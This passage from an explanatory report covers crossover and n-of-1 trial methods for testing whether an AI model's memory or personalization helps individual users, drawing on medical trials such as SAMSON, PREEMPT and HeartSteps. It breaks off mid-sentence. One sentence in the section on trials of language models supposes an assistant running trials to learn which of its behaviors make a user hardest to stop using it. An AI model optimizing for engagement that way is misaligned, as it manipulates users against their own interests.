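The times may change for reasons unrelated to memory. Suppose practice makes the consultant 0.05 hours faster every week. If memory were off for the first eight weeks and on for the last eight, practice alone would make memory appear to save 0.4 hours. Alternating the settings weekly, always starting with memory off, would reduce this error to 0.05 hours. Randomizing the order within each pair of weeks removes the error on average, but not in every trial. The sequence ABBA removes a steady trend exactly, because both settings have an average position of 2.5. Kravitz and Duan therefore consider ABBA and its reverse, BAAB, more robust than simple alternation in a trial with four periods.

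Serial correlation means that measurements close together in time resemble each other. A user who is tired on Tuesday is probably still tired on Wednesday. In the simplest model, the correlation between scores on neighboring days is ρ, between scores two days apart it is ρ², and so on. If ρ is 0.5, seven daily scores contain about as much information on the week's average as 2.9 independent ones. Treating all seven as independent would make the standard error more than a third too small, and ordinary good and bad spells could be mistaken for effects of the assistant.

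Averaging the scores within each period and comparing neighboring periods avoids most of this problem. A bad spell that covers both periods cancels out in the difference. A long washout weakens that protection by moving the two periods further apart. Correcting for serial correlation may also matter little in practice. In the chronic-pain trial described below, the researchers left it out of their models after finding in a preliminary analysis that it changed the results very slightly.

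Carryover is a more serious problem because it biases the estimate. Suppose memory saves 0.6 hours in the week it is on, and half of that saving persists into the next week because the consultant reuses the same outline. If the settings alternate weekly, nearly every week with memory off follows a week with it on, and so still saves 0.3 hours. The trial would estimate a saving of 0.3 hours, half the true figure.

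Kravitz and Duan describe two kinds of washout. In a physical washout, the person waits until the earlier treatment has worn off. In an analytical washout, treatment continues, and the analysis gives less weight to measurements taken soon after a switch. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid give the example of ignoring the first day of a week-long period, which works well when the effect of one treatment fades as the other's begins. If the effect outlasts the whole period, only a physical washout can help, and the longer the effect lasts, the longer the trial takes.

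### When the treatment is an assistant

An assistant's memory stops working as soon as the user turns it off, but what the user has learned from it carries over. In a week with memory on, the assistant might add a one-page summary because this client asked for one last spring. The consultant now remembers that too, and will write the summary in weeks with memory off. A washout period, which gives a drug time to leave the body, can't remove this benefit, so it counts toward both settings. The trial therefore estimates the value of keeping memory on, given what the consultant has already learned from it. That is the right quantity for deciding what to do next, but it understates what memory has contributed so far.

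The treatment also changes during the trial, because the memory keeps filling up. If the memory saves no time in the first pair and the saving grows steadily to 1.2 hours in the last, the average is 0.6 hours, half of what the consultant would save now. One solution is to let the memory fill for a month or two, freeze a copy, and use that copy in every period with memory on. The result then applies to a memory of that size. If the product can't freeze its memory, the consultant should at least keep conversations in the "off" weeks from adding to it, and look for a trend in the differences from pair to pair.

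Developers may replace the underlying model halfway through the trial. Pairing gives some protection, since a new model in week nine affects both halves of every later pair. But the new model may also change how much memory helps, and eight pairs are too few to detect that change.

Tasks also vary, from a two-page update to a market analysis, and this may account for much of the 1.2-hour standard deviation. The consultant can reduce the standard deviation by forecasting how long each report will take before learning which setting it gets, then adjusting for the forecast. In METR's first trial with software developers, forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If the consultant's forecasts predicted the differences within pairs equally well, the standard deviation would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 hours, and eight pairs would be as informative as twelve or thirteen without forecasts.

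These complications determine which questions suit the design. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid recommend it for long-lasting conditions and for treatments that start working quickly, stop working quickly and have no lasting effects. It suits tests of answer style, because a user can get a brief answer to one question and a detailed answer to the next. It also suits tests of reminders if the outcome is whether the user did the task that day. It suits tests of habit formation less well, because a habit is meant to outlast the reminders.

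Alternating between versions of an assistant each week is a poor way to measure long-term skill or attachment. A student who understands a method of proof after a week of tailored hints still understands it the following week, so the comparison would hide the benefit of the hints. In the four-week British trial of companion-like assistants, people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations built up over the month, and a week with a less warm version would probably not reset it. A single user can't reliably measure either outcome alone, so researchers have to assign different people to different versions and follow them for months.

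### Randomizing by task, by day or by week

Shorter periods give more comparisons but leave each version less time to work. To see how much this choice affects precision, suppose a user gives the assistant four tasks a day, six days a week, for eight weeks, and rates each result from 0 to 10. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 between tasks on the same day. Differences between days in the same week add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, and differences between weeks add the same amount. The table assumes no carryover and that each pair consists of neighboring tasks, days or weeks.

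| Coin decides | Pairs | Standard error | 95% interval | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of tasks | 96 | 0.22 | ±0.43 | Effects spill over into the next task |
| Each pair of days | 24 | 0.26 | ±0.54 | Work that lasts several days gets both versions |
| Each pair of weeks | 4 | 0.44 | ±1.40 | Too few pairs for any but very large effects |

Switching from tasks to days loses little precision, but switching from days to weeks loses a lot, mainly because four differences are far too few to estimate their variability well. The best choice is therefore the shortest period that contains the whole effect. For answer style, that is a single task. For a morning reminder, it is a day, because the reminder affects the rest of the day. Memory of a project helps only when the user returns to the project, which may take a week. METR randomized by task in its developer trials. The first trial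 averaged about 15 tasks per developer, so it was structured like a series of n-of-1 trials, although its main result was an average across developers.

The order of the periods can also affect whether people finish a trial. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid describe a study of well-being activities with six five-day periods, three with a chosen activity and three without. Of the 20 possible sequences, the researchers used only the 12 that had at least three switches and did not start with two periods of the usual routine, since a dull start might make people quit. As a result, periods without the activity tended to come later, which complicated the analysis. People who depend on an assistant's memory might also quit if a trial starts with two weeks without it.

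### Own profile, another person's profile and no profile

A trial with only two settings can't separate the effect of the right information from that of any information. The SAMSON trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), solved a similar problem with statins, which lower cholesterol. It recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects that started within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 in an app every day.

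In SAMSON, symptoms averaged 8.0 in months with no tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. People did feel much worse when they took the statin, but about 90% of the increase also occurred with placebo. A trial with only statin and placebo months would have found two similar scores and left open whether these people would have had the same symptoms without tablets. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares SAMSON with StatinWISE, a trial of 200 patients that had no tablet-free months. StatinWISE also found similar scores with both kinds of tablet, but could not show how much of the discomfort came from taking a tablet.

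The months without tablets also helped to rule out carryover. If lingering statin effects had raised the placebo scores, they should have raised the scores in those months too, but those scores were low.

In a trial of an assistant, the user's own profile corresponds to the statin, another person's profile to the placebo, and no profile to the empty bottle. The user would try each condition several times, in random order. If both profiles beat no profile by the same amount, the benefit comes from something they share, such as longer answers or the appearance of personal attention. If only the user's own profile helps, the benefit comes from its details about the user. Unlike a placebo tablet, a wrong profile can do harm, so it should come from someone in a similar situation.

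SAMSON's designers originally planned to tell each patient what share of their side effects the placebo reproduced:

(placebo − no tablet) / (statin − no tablet)

Calculating a ratio for each patient failed because some patients had almost no extra symptoms on the statin, or even fewer than without it, so the denominator was close to zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. Howard and colleagues instead pooled the patients' scores and calculated a single ratio, 0.90. A trial of profiles could fail in the same way. If a user scored 6.0 with no profile, 6.1 with their own and 6.5 with someone else's, the wrong profile would appear to produce 500% of the benefit of their own. Reporting the differences in points avoids this problem.

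Patients could stop the tablets early in any month when symptoms became intolerable, then start the next bottle the following month. About half the participants did so at least once, and early stops occurred in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months. Using the improved scores after stopping would have made the tablets look better than they were, so the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates for the main comparison. A user who turns memory off in the middle of a bad week creates the same problem. The whole week should still count as a week with memory on, or the trial will undercount memory's worst failures.

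Howard and colleagues also explain why informal experiments had convinced these patients that statins caused their symptoms. People tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and would probably have improved anyway. They restart it when they feel well, and are then likely to feel worse whether or not the drug is responsible. After patients stopped the statin, their symptoms more than halved within three days on 55% of occasions, but this was at least as common after they stopped placebo. Similarly, if a user turns on an assistant's memory whenever work is going badly, work will probably improve afterward even if memory doesn't help.

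### Trials of language models

There seems to be no published n-of-1 trial of an assistant's memory or profile. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a proposal that suggests an assistant could run such trials on each of its users. It could alternate between answers with and without memory, or between a formal and a casual style, from one session or day to the next. The assistant would start from what works for most users and rely more on the individual's results as they accumulate. It would experiment when the results were uncertain and stop when the pattern was clear. The data could stay on the user's device.

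The paper contains no trial data. Its example is an invented migraine patient. A model proposes treatments for the patient, and a trial then tests the two most promising against a placebo. The trial has six two-week periods, so the patient would receive each option only twice. The consultant's results show that even eight pairs may not be enough to settle a decision, and two periods per option would add little to the prior unless the effect were very large.

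Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues also list engagement, satisfaction and task success as outcomes that such a system could measure. An assistant that ran these trials to increase engagement could gather good evidence about which of its behaviors makes it hardest for a particular user to stop using it.

### Whether running a trial improves outcomes

An n-of-1 trial can give an unbiased answer and still fail to help the user, because the answer may come too late, make no difference to the decision or be ignored. Researchers can test whether running these trials helps people by randomly assigning some to run one and others to usual care.

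The PREEMPT trial tested n-of-1 trials in a study of 215 people who had chronic muscle, bone or joint pain. Those in the n-of-1 group worked with their clinician to choose two treatments, which could be drugs, massage, exercise or combinations of these. They compared the treatments over two to four pairs of periods, each one or two weeks long, and answered daily questions in an app. *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, by Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, reports how much pain interfered with daily life six months after the start. This interference fell in both groups, and by 1.36 points more in the n-of-1 group on a scale from 41 to 78, with an interval from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse, so a small benefit is possible. The protocol, *The PREEMPT study*, had called for 244 patients. The n-of-1 group reported more shared decision-making about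 their medication, and 88% said the app could help people like them.

The patients' results help explain the weak effect. Kravitz, Marois and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, looked at 87 people who had finished their trials. Only 24% of the trials showed a statistically clear difference in pain between the two treatments. Three patients had clear results that contradicted their initial preference, and none of them switched. About three quarters of those with unclear results still stated a firm preference afterward. In interviews, patients said they had paid at least as much attention to their daily scores and their own impressions as to the final analysis.

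Results for other conditions are similar. Samuel and colleagues found twelve trials that compared running n-of-1 trials with usual care, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, and it had not truly randomized its participants. At most one of the twelve reached its planned size, so many could have missed a moderate benefit. The largest, *I-STOP-Afib* (Marcus, 2021), tested whether people with an intermittently irregular heartbeat could identify their own triggers, such as alcohol or caffeine. Testing triggers did not clearly improve quality of life, with a difference of 2.0 points and an interval from −0.9 to 5.0. Participants who had tested their triggers reported 40% fewer episodes than the control group, but they knew which group they were in and counted the episodes themselves, so expectation may account for some of that difference.

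The benefit of running these trials could be hard to detect even if everyone followed their results. Suppose the true savings of many consultants like the one in the example follow the population prior, with a mean of 0.2 hours a report and a standard deviation of 0.3. Without a trial, all of them would leave memory on, although about a quarter would be faster with it off. Each consultant runs eight pairs, combines the result with the prior, and turns memory off if the combined estimate is below zero. This happens only if reports in the trial take at least 0.4 hours longer on average with memory, which occurs in about one trial in eight. The average saving across all the consultants rises from 0.200 to 0.211 hours, a gain of about 40 seconds a report. Even a perfect trial would add less than three minutes a report, because memory already suits most of these consultants.

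If savings varied just as much between users but averaged zero, no default would be better than any other, and the same eight-pair trial would add about four minutes of savings per report. Whether a trial is worth running therefore depends on how much users differ and how close the average effect is to zero, neither of which can be estimated from one person's data.

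## Telling lasting differences between users from noise

Suppose 100 consultants each run the eight-pair trial described in the previous section. Their estimates would range from about an hour lost per report to more than an hour saved. But they would range almost as widely if memory saved every consultant exactly 12 minutes, because each estimate has a standard error of 0.42 hours. Anyone trying to explain why memory suits some users better than others first needs to know how much of the spread is noise.

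### Four sources of variation

Medicine has the same problem. In *Individual therapy* (2001), the statistician Stephen Senn pointed out that nobody knew how much of the variation in patients' responses was genetic, because researchers rarely designed trials that could show whether patients differed in their response at all. The results of any trial mix four kinds of variation.

| Source | Example | What it takes to measure it |
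|---|---|---|
| Versions of the assistant | Reports take less time with memory on, averaged over everyone | Both versions, assigned at random |
| Users | Some consultants write faster than others with either version | Several reports from each user |
| User-by-treatment interaction | Memory repeatedly saves some consultants more time than others | Both versions, at least twice each, for the same users |
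| Occasions | One report is harder than the next | The same version, at least twice, for the same users |

*Submitted for Your Consideration* points out that a two-period crossover trial, in which each patient takes each of two treatments once, cannot separate lasting differences in how patients respond to the treatments from variation between occasions.

Differences between users are also easy to mistake for interaction. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, had 90 people rate messages that encouraged exercise. GPT-4o wrote some of the messages using the person's personality scores and others without them. Differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation in ratings, but using the personality scores had no detectable effect on ratings of individual messages. Some people gave higher ratings than others, as they might have if everyone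 had received the same messages. People who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages as more personalized overall, but the model decided which messages to send, so the researchers did not randomize that share.

To separate people's lasting views on a question from passing ones, researchers need to ask it more than once. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzes answers that 2,057 people gave to 49 survey questions on two occasions. Once each question's average was subtracted, 6% of the variation came from lasting differences between people across all the questions, and 55% came from people's lasting views on particular questions. The other 39% did not last from one occasion to the next.

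### When a "responder" is only an occasion

Medical researchers often call patients who improve on a drug "responders", as if response were a permanent trait. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 patients took two doses of the same drug.

| | Responded to the higher dose | Did not respond to the higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the lower dose | 20 | 8 |
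| Did not respond to the lower dose | 14 | 29 |

Fourteen patients responded only to the higher dose, which is unsurprising. But eight responded only to the lower dose, and drugs don't normally work at a low dose and fail at a higher one. Senn attributes this to response varying from occasion to occasion, so these eight may have taken the lower dose in a good spell and the higher dose in a bad one. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might have concluded that eight patients needed one drug and 14 needed the other.

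The results do show some consistency. Of the 28 patients who responded to the lower dose, 71% also responded to the higher one, compared with 33% of the other 43. But the same pattern would appear if some patients tend to get better whatever they take, and we can't rule that out without placebo results.

Senn's other example is a headache trial in which 60% of people are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% after a placebo. The results would be the same whether paracetamol worked every time for 60% of people or 60% of the time for everyone. Similarly, if users prefer detailed answers 60% of the time, 60% of them may always want detail, or everyone may want it for 60% of their questions. The assistant should learn about the user in the first case and look at the question in the second.

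### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. Senn gives the example of a patient who enters a drug trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90. After she takes the drug, it is 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual blood pressure may be 125/85 and she had a bad day followed by a good one. Because the trial admits only people with high readings, the group's average will probably fall even if the drug does nothing.

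A developer who selects users by their results runs into the same problem. Suppose the developer finds the users who seem to do worst with memory, clears their stored profiles and measures them again. These users will probably do better, whether or not clearing the profiles helped. To find out whether it helped, the developer can clear the profiles of a random half of these users and compare the two halves.

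### Subtracting the noise

Researchers can estimate the noise and remove it from the total:

variance of observed user differences = true variance + sampling variance

Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, write the right-hand side as ψ² + 2σ²/k, where ψ is the standard deviation of the users' true effects, σ is the standard deviation of one user's results across occasions with the same version, and k is the number of pairs. The factor of 2 appears because each pair contains two noisy measurements.

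For the consultants, each eight-pair average has a sampling variance of 0.42², or about 0.18. Suppose the 100 estimates have a mean of 0.2 hours and a standard deviation of 0.52, which is a variance of 0.27. Subtracting 0.18 leaves a true variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 hours. The mean of 0.2 hours and standard deviation of 0.3 hours are the population prior in the single-user analysis.

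In a hypothetical trial, users rate their results from 0 to 10 with and without personalization. The average effect is 0.2 points, the observed individual effects have a standard deviation of 1.0, and each has a standard error of 0.9. The standard deviation of the true effects is therefore √(1.0² − 0.9²) = √0.19, or about 0.44. If the effects follow a normal distribution, only about 32% of users are harmed, although 42% appear to be. The table shows how much the true effects could differ when the observed results look almost the same.

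| True pattern | Standard deviation of true effects | Sampling error | Users who appear harmed | Users who are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the variation is real | 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Normal distribution of effects | 0.44 | 0.9 | 42% | 32% |
| One user in ten loses 1.1 points, the rest gain 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 40% | 10% |
| All the variation is noise | 0 | 1.0 | 42% | 0% |

If all the variation were noise, everyone would gain 0.2 points, but 42% would still appear harmed. With a good estimate of the sampling error, researchers can use the subtraction to rule out the top and bottom rows. They can't use it to distinguish the two middle rows, which have the same true variance but very different shares of harmed users. Any claim about the percentage of users harmed therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

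The estimate of the true variance is uncertain. With 100 users and a sampling error known to be 0.9, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0 to about 0.73. The data would be consistent both with no lasting differences between users and with differences more than three times as large as the average effect.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

A hierarchical model estimates the population and the individuals together. It assumes that users' true effects vary around a population mean T with variance ψ², and that each user's observed effect varies around their true effect with variance 2σ²/k. After estimating these quantities from everyone's data, it pulls each user's result toward the mean, just as the population prior did in the single-user trial:

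estimated effect = T + w × (observed effect − T), where w = ψ² / (ψ² + 2σ²/k)

Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. With more pairs per user, or larger true differences between users, w approaches 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the user's own data. In the rating example, where w is 0.19, a user whose own data show a loss of 1 point has a shrunken estimate of 0.2 + 0.19 × (−1.2) = −0.03. Under the normal model, the chance that personalization harms this user is only about 53%.

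Shrinkage corrects for regression to the mean in advance. The 10% of users with the largest observed gains would average 1.96 points in this trial but only about 0.53 in a repeat. Their shrunken estimates would also average about 0.53.

Acting on the raw results can be worse than ignoring them. If the developer leaves personalization on for everyone, the average benefit is 0.20 points. Switching it off for the 42% of users who appear harmed lowers the average to 0.19, because many of them were benefiting. Switching it off only for the roughly 15% with a negative shrunken estimate raises the average to 0.21. If the developer knew every user's true effect and switched it off only for those it harmed, the average would be 0.29.

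However, shrinkage can hide a few users who truly differ from the rest. In the table's third pattern, a user who truly loses 1.1 points, and whose measured loss is also 1.1 points, would get an estimate of about −0.05. The best response to a worrying individual result is usually to collect more data from that user.

Researchers who ignore interaction also overstate how precisely they know the average. Suppose 20 consultants complete eight pairs each. If we treat the 160 differences as independent, the standard error of the average saving is about 0.098 hours. Araujo and colleagues' formula gives 0.116 hours, because consultants differ and 20 is a small sample of them.

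### Predicting one half of the data from the other

A simpler check is to split each user's data in half and see whether the effect in one half predicts the effect in the other. *Mastering variation* (Senn, 2014) describes a thought experiment of this kind. Patients with high blood pressure take a drug and a placebo in random order, then repeat the trial. If response is a lasting trait, patients who gained most the first time will tend to gain most the second time; otherwise, the first result won't predict the second. The repeat is needed because a single trial would look the same in both cases.

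The check must compare differences between versions, not raw scores. A generous user gives high ratings in both halves, so raw scores will correlate even if everyone benefits equally. Splitting the data into odd- and even-numbered pairs tests whether an effect is consistent within the trial, while splitting it into the first and second months tests whether the effect lasts.

Users can differ by a meaningful amount even when the correlation is weak. In the rating example, half the data has twice the sampling variance, 1.62, so the expected correlation is 0.19 / (0.19 + 1.62), or about 0.10. With 100 users, the standard error of a correlation that small is also about 0.10, so the check could easily miss the differences between users.

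### Micro-randomized trials

Software can collect much more data per user by randomizing each small decision. In a micro-randomized trial, each person is randomly assigned to receive an intervention or not at every decision point, and researchers measure the outcome soon afterward. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which an app could randomize more than 100 times per person in four months. The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, ran for 42 days with 37 adults and randomized the app's suggestions up to five times a day, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

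The design resembles a series of n-of-1 trials, but researchers usually use it mainly to estimate the average effect across people and time, and then to look for circumstances in which the intervention works better. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* contrasts the short-term responses measured this way with the long-term outcomes that ordinary randomized trials measure. The design can also test systems that use language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study in which one of five systems, some of them using a language model, is chosen at random each day to produce a motivational message.

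A study could randomly decide before each answer whether the assistant may use its memory. Suppose a user rates 100 answers, half of them with memory, and the ratings vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the estimated effect of memory for that user would be 0.3, a third of the sampling error in the earlier example, and w would rise from 0.19 to about 0.68. As with any short period, this works only if the effect of memory doesn't carry over to later answers.

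### The HeartSteps resampling test

A personalized system can also mistake noise for a lasting difference while it is learning. Suppose an app happens to send a few walking suggestions just before a user would have gone out anyway. The app then forecasts a larger benefit from suggestions and sends more of them, and a graph of its forecasts may look as if it has learned something about that user.

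Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this and applied it to a later HeartSteps trial of 91 people with mildly high blood pressure. Participants wore an activity tracker for a week, then received suggestions at random for another week. After that, a learning algorithm decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion, with the goal of increasing steps in the next 30 minutes. It learned separately for each user, starting from assumptions based on a pilot study. Its choices remained partly random, but a suggestion was more likely when the predicted benefit was larger.

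Ghosh and colleagues analyzed the first 90 days after the tracker-only week. They excluded users who were rarely available for suggestions, for example because they were driving, and kept 63. They counted a user as apparently personalized if the algorithm's forecasts favored the same choice at least 90% of the time. Eighteen users met this threshold. Sending a suggestion seemed consistently better for 17 of them, and not sending one seemed consistently better for the other.

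To find out how often chance alone would produce this, they simulated the trial again without any benefit from suggestions:

1. They fitted a model of each user's steps, based on the user's circumstances and on whether the app had sent a suggestion.
2. They set the effect of suggestions to zero, but kept the user's actual circumstances and the ups and downs in steps that the model did not explain.
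3. They ran the learning algorithm again from the start, with new random choices, and counted the users who appeared personalized.
4. They repeated this 500 times.

They also tested whether the forecasts depended on three features of the user's situation: whether the user's steps at that time of day had recently varied more than usual, whether the user was at home or work, and whether the user had engaged with the app the day before. For each test, they removed only that feature's effect.

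| Apparent pattern | Users in the real trial | Users in the 500 simulations without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One choice consistently better | 18 of 63 | As many or more in about a fifth |
| Sending consistently better | 17 of 63 | Never as many |
| Not sending consistently better | 1 of 63 | Always more |
| Benefit depends on recent variation in steps | 39 of 60 | Never as many |
| Benefit depends on location | 7 of 12 | Never as many |
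| Benefit depends on engagement | 4 of 43 | More than in the real trial |

The total of 18 was unremarkable because the simulations also produced many users for whom suggestions seemed useless or worse, probably because the algorithm deducted something for the burden of frequent messages, which made an ineffective suggestion look worse than none. Counting only the users for whom sending seemed better gives a much clearer result. Ghosh and colleagues added that count after the combined one, as a refinement, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But unlike the combined result, it persisted when they varied the 90% cutoff.

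They then compared each of the 18 users with simulations of that same user. Thirteen had forecasts so consistent that chance was an unlikely explanation, while chance could easily explain the other five. The team had expected the engagement feature to be useful, but all four users who seemed to show the pattern could have done so by chance.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm detected real effects of its suggestions, but weaker evidence that users differ. Ghosh and colleagues say an algorithm has personalized for a user if it learns which choice works better for that user and keeps making it, even if the same choice is best for everyone. They compare the real data with simulations in which suggestions help nobody. If suggestions instead helped everybody equally, the algorithm would learn this faster for some users than for others, and 17 users could still stand out. Testing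 for lasting differences would require simulations that give every user the same average benefit. The dependence on recent variation is similarly limited as evidence that users differ, because most of the 39 users showed it in the same direction, and a single rule for everyone might capture it.

The method also assumes that the model of users' steps is correct and that the effects of suggestions stay the same for 90 days. It accounts for randomness in the algorithm's choices, but not for chance differences in who joined the trial. It also can't show whether the algorithm increased walking overall, because everyone in the analysis had the algorithm.

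### Later work on learning algorithms

Some of the same researchers applied the test to Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from 72 people. For 70 days, the algorithm decided twice a day whether to prompt each person. The researchers examined 16 combinations of circumstances. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when people had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. A similar pattern in the morning, among poor brushers who had received more prompts, looked just as promising on a graph but was probably due to chance.

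Oralytics learned one rule from everyone's data, which could take a person's recent brushing into account. In simulations, this shared rule led to an average brushing score of 69.7, compared with 69.4 when the algorithm learned separately for each person. The simulated people differed, because each had a model fitted to one participant's data, but 140 decisions per person were apparently too few for separate learning to do better. A hierarchical model would be a compromise between the two approaches.

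Trials that randomly assign people to use a learning algorithm or not can answer the question that resampling leaves open. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial with 7,711 people. In the first month, average daily steps rose by 676 with the algorithm, 467 with random messages, 440 with a fixed scheme and 390 with no messages. In the second month, the algorithm's lead over the fixed scheme fell from 236 steps to 136. These figures suggest a modest average benefit from the algorithm. They do not show that users differed, because an algorithm that only learned what works best for everyone could also outperform random and fixed messages.

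*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes plans for a smaller, longer trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks and randomly assign about half of them to algorithmic personalization. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the next version of HeartSteps will aim to improve people's attitudes toward physical activity instead of their step counts, because attitudes seem to matter more for keeping up the habit.

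### How much weight to give a lack of evidence

In the 2014 lecture, Senn said that "nobody knows" whether people differ strongly in how they respond to treatment. The later article *Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that the common belief that they do lacks sound statistical evidence. Critics can fairly reply that this lack of evidence means little when so few trials could have provided any. *Response heterogeneity* explains that such trials, in which patients receive each treatment more than once, are rare because they are often too long, too expensive or unethical.

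Even a suitable trial needs a lot of data. In the rating example, about 200 users would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 0.2 points. Detecting the variation between users would take about 350 users, even though its standard deviation is twice the average effect. Collecting more pairs from each user is more efficient than adding users. With four times as many pairs per user, about 35 users would be enough.

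One large medical trial looked for lasting differences in how patients respond to blood pressure drugs and found them. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* reports results from 270 people in Sweden who took four common drugs in random order, without knowing which they were taking, and were due to repeat two of them. Treatment periods typically lasted eight weeks. The protocol, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, explains that without repetition, a drug might seem to suit a patient only because they took it in a better season.

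For four of the six pairs of drugs, people differed consistently in which drug lowered their blood pressure more. The researchers ruled out large differences of this kind for the other two pairs, including the pair of lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormone system. They estimated from a model that choosing the best drug for each person could lower systolic pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average, but the trial did not test a way of making that choice in practice. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that evidence is still lacking on how to guide personalized therapy, which often requires a combination of drugs.

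The PHYSIC results show that Senn's doubts don't justify assuming that people respond alike. They also support Senn's insistence on repeated comparisons, because whether people responded differently depended on which two drugs the researchers compared. If users responded differently to one feature of an assistant, such as the length of its answers, that would not show that they respond differently to its memory. Nor would it guarantee a gain from tailoring, as Li and Brunskill (2026) also point out in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*.

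PRISM-X may already provide suitable data for assistants, since its 530 participants each rated the same four models in four conversations. Researchers could check whether a person's preference for the individually tuned model over the pooled one in two conversations predicts their preference in the other two. The conversations were about different subjects, so a weak correlation could mean either that users hardly differ or that their preferences depend on the subject.

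## Testing claims that some groups of users benefit more

Developers often report that a new feature "works for heavy users but not for beginners". Such a claim is easier to test than a claim about individuals, because each group contains many people and nobody has to try both versions. But the claim is that the feature's effect differs between the two groups, and many reports include no test of that difference.

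### Comparing effects, not p-values

In this invented trial, a developer turns on an assistant's memory for a random half of 512 users and measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the 512 are heavy users and half are beginners. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true figure were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

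| | Gain from memory | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 6.0 | 1.1 to 10.9 | 0.02 |
| Beginners | 3.0 | −1.9 to 7.9 | 0.23 |
| Heavy users minus beginners | 3.0 | −3.9 to 9.9 | 0.40 |

The developer's claim concerns the third row, whose figures are consistent with beginners gaining more than heavy users. The first two rows seem to support the claim only because one result is significant and the other isn't. Without other evidence that the groups differ, the best estimate for both is the overall gain of 4.5 points.

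This mistake is easy to make even when the groups are identical. If memory raised everyone's satisfaction by 4.5 points, each group would have about a 44% chance of a significant result, and exactly one group would be significant in about half of trials. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that this error is the second most common reason so many studies seem to find interactions, after trying different ways of splitting the data until one gives a significant result.

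Before the trial starts, the developer also has to decide who counts as a heavy user. If "heavy" means sending many messages during the trial, memory can change who is in the group. People who find memory annoying may stop using the assistant, so the heavy users with memory will mostly be people who like it.

### Star signs in a heart attack trial

Testing many groups produces false findings even if each test is done correctly. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer can easily reach 20 by splitting users by age, gender, country, device, occupation and so on. Trying 10, 20 and 50 messages a week as the cutoff for heavy use adds more tests, even if only one appears in the report. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 would keep the overall risk under 5%, but it would miss more real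 differences, and it works only if someone has counted all the tests. (The same caution applies to group differences in the benchmark UXBench Pro, covered in "Using simulated users and model judges in place of people".)

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths over five weeks. The researchers also divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be.

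| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Odds of death with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| All others | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

These death counts come from a table by EBCTCG, a group that combines the results of breast cancer trials. The table lists one count as 564, but it must be 654 for the rows to add up to 804.

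Testing the difference between the two groups of signs would not have exposed this false finding, because the p-value for that difference is below 0.01. The test is valid only if researchers chose the groups without looking at the results. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so researchers who pick the worst pair afterward will find a much larger gap than a single planned comparison usually would.

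A false finding about a medically meaningful group is harder to recognize than the one about Geminis and Libras. In the same trial, aspirin also appeared not to help people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack. Those differences were about as large as the one between star signs, and other evidence supported neither. A doctor who trusted them would have withheld an effective drug from these patients.

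### Why interactions need such large trials

A trial large enough to measure an average effect is usually far too small to compare groups. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated how much larger the trial would need to be.

Take a trial with N users, half of them with memory, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 users, so its standard error is

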